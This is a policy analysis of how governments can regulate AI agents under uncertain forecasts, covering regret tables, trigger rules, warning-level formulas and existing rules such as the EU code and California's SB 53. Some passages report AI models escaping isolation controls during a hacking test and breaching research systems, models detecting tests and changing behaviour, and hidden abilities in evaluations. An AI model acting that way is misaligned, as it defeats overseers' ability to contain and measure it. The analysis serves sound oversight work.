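- Strict rule now: 0.90 × 5 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 6 = 4.86
- Rule that tightens on a trigger: 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.32

Waiting is now the option with the lowest average loss. If the government has good reason to trust those probabilities and can bear a loss of 20, it should wait. The trigger rule would raise the average loss by 0.44 but cut the worst loss from 20 to 9.

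If the advisers can't agree on the probabilities, they can ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one policy to the other. Let c be the probability of continued progress and f the probability of fast progress. Compared with waiting, the trigger rule costs 1 more under slow progress but saves 3 under continued progress and 11 under fast progress. It therefore has the lower expected loss when 3c + 11f is greater than 1 − c − f, or

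4c + 12f > 1

A 25% chance of continued progress reaches that threshold even if fast progress is impossible, and so does a chance of fast progress just over 8% even if continued progress is impossible. People who disagree widely about AI can still be on the same side of the threshold. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, recommends using benefit-cost analysis in much this way, to find which combinations of views change the ranking of the options and then look for actions that do well across many combinations.

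This approach influenced a 2007 debate in the US Congress about whether federal terrorism insurance saved taxpayers money. Two government bodies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues describe a study that varied this assumption and 16 others. In that study, the insurance saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed the program.

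### Remote cases and vivid stories

Comparing policies by their largest regret ignores probability. The trigger rule would come out best even if fast progress had one chance in a million, and a critic can fairly object that this gives remote cases too much weight. In this example, the trigger rule still has the smallest maximum regret without the fast column, at 1, compared with 3 for waiting and 5 for the strict rule. Whenever an unlikely column contains the largest numbers, a government should rerun the comparison without it.

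Another weakness of regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Adding a total ban on agents, with losses of 20, 10 and 0, lowers the smallest loss under fast progress from 6 to 0. The trigger rule's largest regret then rises to 9 and the strict rule's to only 6, so the strict rule ranks first, even though the ban itself has a largest regret of 20. Officials should therefore list only options they would really consider, and look at the losses as well as the regrets.

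The trigger rule's advantage also depends on the trigger firing in time. If it fired too late under fast progress, raising the loss from 9 to 12, the rule's largest regret would be 6 and the strict rule would be the safer choice.

Adding detail to a written scenario makes it feel more likely, but every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario had six independent features, each with a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all six coming true would be less than 2%. The Take-Off scenario includes an AI system with concealed goals, an arms race with China and a public-private partnership that controls the best American models. Because it is the only scenario with a capability score of 5, readers may conclude that very capable AI must come with all three.

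Some developers of scenarios want them to be striking. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The future of AI*, chose its five scenarios as "thought-provoking" starting points as well as for their plausibility. Striking scenarios are useful because officials won't plan for a future they have never pictured. Planners can use the stories to find possible problems, then test the policy against each feature separately. For example, very capable AI that stays under control would still threaten jobs but would call for different safeguards from AI that doesn't. Robust decision making does this testing systematically, and its choice of futures depends less on which ones make a good story. It still depends on the ranges and the model that people put in, as the original water plan did when it left out the climate.

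### Decisions due within a year

A scenario for 2030 may be too coarse for an official who has to decide by next autumn. In both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, while the Take-Off and Transformation Economy scenarios reach high capability from 2029. An official could read all five scenarios and learn almost nothing about how much agents' capabilities might vary in late 2027.

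A near-term forecast is more useful for a decision that can be reversed in a year, such as the size of next year's testing budget. Long scenarios are better suited to choices made now that will still be binding in 2030, such as a data centre, a school curriculum or the tax office's five-year contract. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* falls between the two, with three 36-month projections that differ in how fast capabilities grow.

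Near-term forecasts can also help to show which of the longer scenarios is unfolding. Several of the differences between them should become visible before 2029:

| Sign | In 2026 | Where a change would point |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UK firms using AI | About a quarter | About half points to Augmented Growth, most firms to Transformation Economy or Take-Off |
| Lag of the best open-weight models | Six to seven months in cybersecurity | A much shorter lag points to Open Frontier, one of 18 months to Transformation Economy |
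| Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs | Slowing, with little firm evidence that AI is the cause | A collapse points to Transformation Economy or Take-Off |

The figure for the lag comes from Mantell and Stewart, and the other two rows come from GO-Science. A forecaster can estimate the probability of seeing each sign at the end of 2027, and officials can compare those estimates with what each scenario implies. No single sign is decisive, since firms might, for example, adopt AI quickly because it is cheap, without replacing many workers.

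The same method can update the choice between the three regulatory policies. Suppose horizons on METR's tests double every 12 months under slow progress, every 4 months under continued progress and every 3 months under fast progress. If the true horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it would be about 61, 142 or 218 hours at the end of June 2027. If about two-thirds of measurements fall within a factor of two of the true horizon, the chance of a published figure above 100 hours is roughly 25% under slow progress, 70% under continued progress and 85% under fast progress.

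For the advisers who gave slow progress a 90% chance, a figure above 100 hours changes the three probabilities to about 75%, 19% and 6% under Bayes' rule. The expected loss from waiting rises to about 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the trigger rule, so even these advisers should prefer the trigger rule. If the figure is below 100 hours, the probability of slow progress rises to 96% and waiting remains the better choice.

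The government would have to allow for the gap between tests and real work, since its losses depend on what agents do outside the laboratory. But its advisers can use the June result even if they disagree about 2030, as long as they agree beforehand on how likely that result would be under each rate of progress.

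## Rules that tighten when agreed signs appear

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, a government that acts on the evidence of December 2026 may choose the wrong rule, but waiting for next June's tests would lose it half a year.

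Drug regulators have an easier problem because a drug doesn't change during its trial. By the time a two-year study of AI agents in offices finished, hardly anyone would still use the products it tested.

A government can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding now what it will do and making the date depend on later evidence. This is why the trigger rule had the smallest maximum regret in the earlier comparison of three policies, provided the trigger fired in time.

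### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if an agreed sign appears. According to a comment published by the news agency AAP, a report by Bengio and colleagues highlights such commitments as a way to reduce severe failures. A usable commitment specifies the sign, who measures it, the action and the time allowed.

Suppose a security agency expects serious trouble once agents can succeed at half of the break-ins that would take an expert a month, or 160 working hours. Its commitment might be:

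| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Sign | An agent's 50% time horizon on a secret set of break-in exercises passes a stated number of hours |
| Who measures it | A public testing body, which gets each new model before release |
| Action | Operators of power and water networks replace equipment that they can't patch |
| Time allowed | 12 months |

If the agency leaves out any of these, the promise becomes easy to escape. A developer can respond to a worrying test result by citing a reassuring one from its own tests if the agency hasn't named who does the testing. Without a time limit, an operator can comply merely by commissioning a study.

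*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest proposal calls for all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each successive threshold before they go further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't yet said where the first threshold should be or what would count as passing. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers can track perplexity during training, so it could give some warning before a model is finished, but it is a poor guide to which dangerous tasks the model will be able to do.

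### Setting the warning level

The security agency needs its sign to appear well before the danger does, because agents keep improving while the operators replace their equipment. The warning level is

W = X / 2^(L/D)

where X is the danger level, L is the time the response takes, and D is the doubling time. L/D is the number of doublings that fit into the response. With a 12-month response and a 7-month doubling time, that is 1.7 doublings, so W is about a third of the danger level. With a 3.6-month doubling time it is 3.3 doublings, and W is a tenth of the danger level.

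For a danger level of 160 hours, the formula gives:

| Time the response takes | Warning level, 7-month doubling | Warning level, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 49 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 50 hours |
| 2 months | 131 hours | 109 hours |

If an agency's response takes a year and it doesn't know which doubling time is right, choosing a warning level is hard, because one level is three times the other. If the response takes two months, the two levels differ by only a fifth. A faster response therefore makes uncertainty in the forecast matter much less. To respond faster, the agency could find the old equipment, pass the legislation and agree the supply contracts beforehand, leaving only the replacement until the sign appears.

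Suppose that at the end of November 2026 the best agents could complete half of 40-hour break-ins, as they reportedly can with METR's software tasks. They would reach 160 hours two doublings later, which is late January 2028 at the slower rate and early July 2027 at the faster one. A one-year response that began in December 2026 would finish nearly two months before agents reached 160 hours at the slower rate, but about five months after they did at the faster one.

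The formula still relies on a forecast, but only for the time the response takes, and it assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the warning level for a response that takes a year would be 11 hours instead of 16.

### Late, noisy and uneven measurements

Nobody will know an agent's true horizon on the day it passes the warning level. Testers may need weeks to get access to the model, run the exercises and check for cheating, and their result will contain some error. Both problems call for a lower trigger:

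T = X / (2^((L + M)/D) × s^1.28)

Here M is the delay before a result arrives, and s is the typical measurement error, meaning that about two-thirds of measurements fall within a factor of s of the truth. The exponent 1.28 comes from the normal curve and gives a 90% chance that a measurement taken when the response has to begin will set off the trigger.

If results arrive two months late and a typical error is a factor of two, the trigger at a 3.6-month doubling time falls from 16 hours to 11 because of the delay, and then to about 4.5 because of the error. With both adjustments, the trigger at a 7-month doubling time is 16.5 hours.

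A trigger this low will sometimes fire far too soon, because measurements can also be too high. If the true horizon were only 1.8 hours, one reading in ten would still set it off, about nine months early at the 3.6-month doubling time. The agency should therefore use the low trigger only for a cheap first step, such as a second measurement by another team, and order new equipment only if the second result agrees.

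The test also has to be reliable at the level that triggers the rule. METR's version 1.1 tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so a rule with a trigger at 49 hours could not have relied on them.

Ability also arrives in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. If the warning level is 16 hours and the best model measures 15, a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 takes the next model to 37 hours. By the time the agency learns that it should begin its response, agents are already 1.2 doublings past the warning level. At the faster rate, the agency loses more than four of its twelve months.

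Waiting for a model to meet a threshold can leave little time to prepare, as OpenAI's Astra shows. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that it did. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because the evidence came from a model that already existed, a hospital waiting for that sign would have had weeks rather than a year to strengthen its defences.

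### What existing rules depend on

A rule can tie its duties to a forecast, a measurement or a date. The main rules for advanced AI in late 2026 combine them differently:

| Instrument | Forecast | Measurement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | No | The company's own tests | No |
| EU code of practice | When a company will pass its next risk tier | Risk tiers based on capability | Review at least every 12 months |
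| California's and New York's laws | No | Training compute and company size, plus reported incidents | Regular reviews and reporting deadlines |
| White House accord | No | No | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

Developers' thresholds are the closest thing to if-then commitments now in use, but the company usually chooses the sign, measures it and carries out the action itself. This makes it easy for a company to conclude late that it has reached a threshold, and METR thought Anthropic might have done so with its July models.

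The EU code relies most on forecasting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's obligations apply to them either way.

For each main risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

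If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must deal with them before going further, for instance by restricting sales or adding safeguards. It must also include a safety margin, similar to the one in the formula above, that allows for improvements made after the test, weak elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

Signatories give the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, an unredacted copy of their plans within five business days of adopting them. The Office could score the estimates in these plans once the forecast dates pass. This would create a new and valuable record of forecasts by people who can see unreleased models.

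California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The larger companies choose their own capability thresholds, but they must publish them, review them every year and keep to their published plans. The state can fine those that don't. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting. Neither law requires a developer to estimate when its models will become dangerous.

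A fixed limit on training compute is easy to apply, but over time it covers more models than lawmakers intended. If the largest training runs grow threefold a year, a limit equal to today's largest run will be a ninth of the largest run in two years. The EU's AI Act has this problem with its limit of 10²⁵ operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the code's chairs wrote that they had drafted the code for about 5 to 15 companies. The limit applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The chairs asked the European Commission to raise the limit or add tests based on capability.

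The steps in the White House accord are tied only to dates. The accord had no deadlines when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

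Companies can commit to fixed dates without a forecast or test, and anyone can check whether a company hired an auditor by New Year's Eve. But the commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the original accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone had found out whether its newest model was dangerous.

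### Measures that help under any forecast

Some measures are worth taking whether agents improve quickly or slowly, because they make later decisions better informed or reduce harms that already exist.

One option is to have developers report what happens inside their companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of hacking ability in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No benchmark of products on sale could have revealed this. Under the EU code, developers also tell the AI Office how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, almost exactly the period that short-range forecasters care about, and how its successors may differ. Employees may notice things their company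 doesn't report, so the code's chairs also want a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes extending such duties by law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally. A rule that applies only at commercial release would miss months of internal use.

Independent access lets outsiders check what companies report. Signatories of the EU code must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules cover models on the market, but some access now goes further. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced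 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication, both of which complicated METR's work at Anthropic.

A government also needs staff who can understand the results. The code's chairs backed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They found the existing staff exceptional but so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from leading AI companies by paying more and hiring much faster than government usually does. Such a unit could run its own tests and track the accuracy of forecasts, so a government would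 already have that expertise when an agreed sign appeared.

Regular review dates reduce the harm a mistake can do, since it lasts only until the next review. The chairs suggested updating the code about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Two years is a long time for this technology. Horizons grow about a hundredfold in that time if they double every 3.6 months, and about elevenfold if they double every 7 months. The code also requires companies to reassess their own plans at least once a year, considering the following 12 months, which better matches the pace of change. Companies must do so sooner if a serious incident or a large change in capability undermines the plan.

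Patching software is useful under every forecast because human attackers can exploit the flaws too. CGTN (2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and ways to fix them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", when AI can give defenders a temporary advantage. The window may close within six to seven months, which is how far freely downloadable models currently lag in cybersecurity. A programme that gives defenders early access but takes a year to install the patches would miss much of that window.

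### How much Anthropic's delay is worth

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A planner might hope this gives everyone six more weeks to prepare.

The next day, the AI Futures Project used its simulation to estimate the effect of Anthropic postponing a training run. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic did not stop its research, so staff and agents can keep finding better methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

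The group has made similar conditional forecasts for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland gives the effect on two earlier milestones:

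| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to every new model. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, since research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude will come before AI reaches the decisive level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. Amodei has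 argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence by that much.

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right. Lifland also says the distributions around the medians are wide. The 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

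Comparing simulations with and without a policy cancels some errors. If every milestone in the model is a year too early, the difference between the two cases may still be about right. But errors won't cancel if they are in the part of the model that the policy changes. For example, if research depended much more on fresh pretraining than the modellers assume, a six-week delay would matter far more.

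The estimate is still good enough for some decisions. If the true delay were ten times as long, it would be about a month, and the security agency whose response was five months late would still be late, so the agency shouldn't postpone anything because of Anthropic's announcement. The estimate doesn't show that the delay was pointless, because the simulation measures when capabilities arrive, not how well Anthropic secures its next model before training it.

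### Gamed signs, moved thresholds and early mistakes

A company that would lose sales when a sign appears has a reason to keep the sign from appearing. It could test its model with a poor scaffold, or divide one large advance into several small ones. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of models, each just short of that description. A model can also undermine a test by itself. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

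Outside testers can catch some models that hide their abilities if they have access to the model's reasoning and to its least restricted version. A rule can also act on more than one sign. If each of two signs has a 70% chance of revealing a dangerous model, and they fail independently, a rule that acts on either will catch 91% of dangerous models. This also causes more false alarms. If each sign has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. A model that hides its ability in one test will probably hide it in a similar one, so the second sign should be of another kind, such as incidents in real use.

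Companies can also move a threshold as they approach it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds, just after Astra had come close to one. A rewrite can tighten or loosen rules, and the evidence suggests that the threshold had some influence on OpenAI in this case. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. Two weeks later, OpenAI still placed Astra above the threshold and required stronger safeguards, although outsiders had no power to make it do so.

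Public rules can make it harder for companies to change their plans quietly. The EU code requires companies to record how and why they changed their plans, and California's law requires them to follow what they have published. A government could go further and require six months' notice before a company raises a threshold, while letting it lower one immediately.

The objection that early rules may regulate the wrong thing is harder to answer, because experts disagree about what to regulate. Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects endless disputes over individual models because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than judge safeguards, though a cap could become outdated, like the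 EU's limit on training compute.

An ordinary trigger rule requires no action until someone finds the agreed sign. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, so a lack of evidence would stop the work. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI accepts that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI. The rule could therefore halt development altogether if applied strictly, or become mere paperwork if applied leniently. For now, Lifland's group opposes relying on safety cases to set the pace of development.

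Lawmakers who can't settle these disputes can limit the damage from a bad choice by making the early steps undemanding and easy to reverse. They can also have a burdensome rule lapse unless they renew it. The EU code already starts with a mild step, in which companies run quick automated tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain date, amount of training compute or stage of development. Worrying results lead to a fuller assessment. If a trigger point is badly chosen, the company has run some unnecessary tests.
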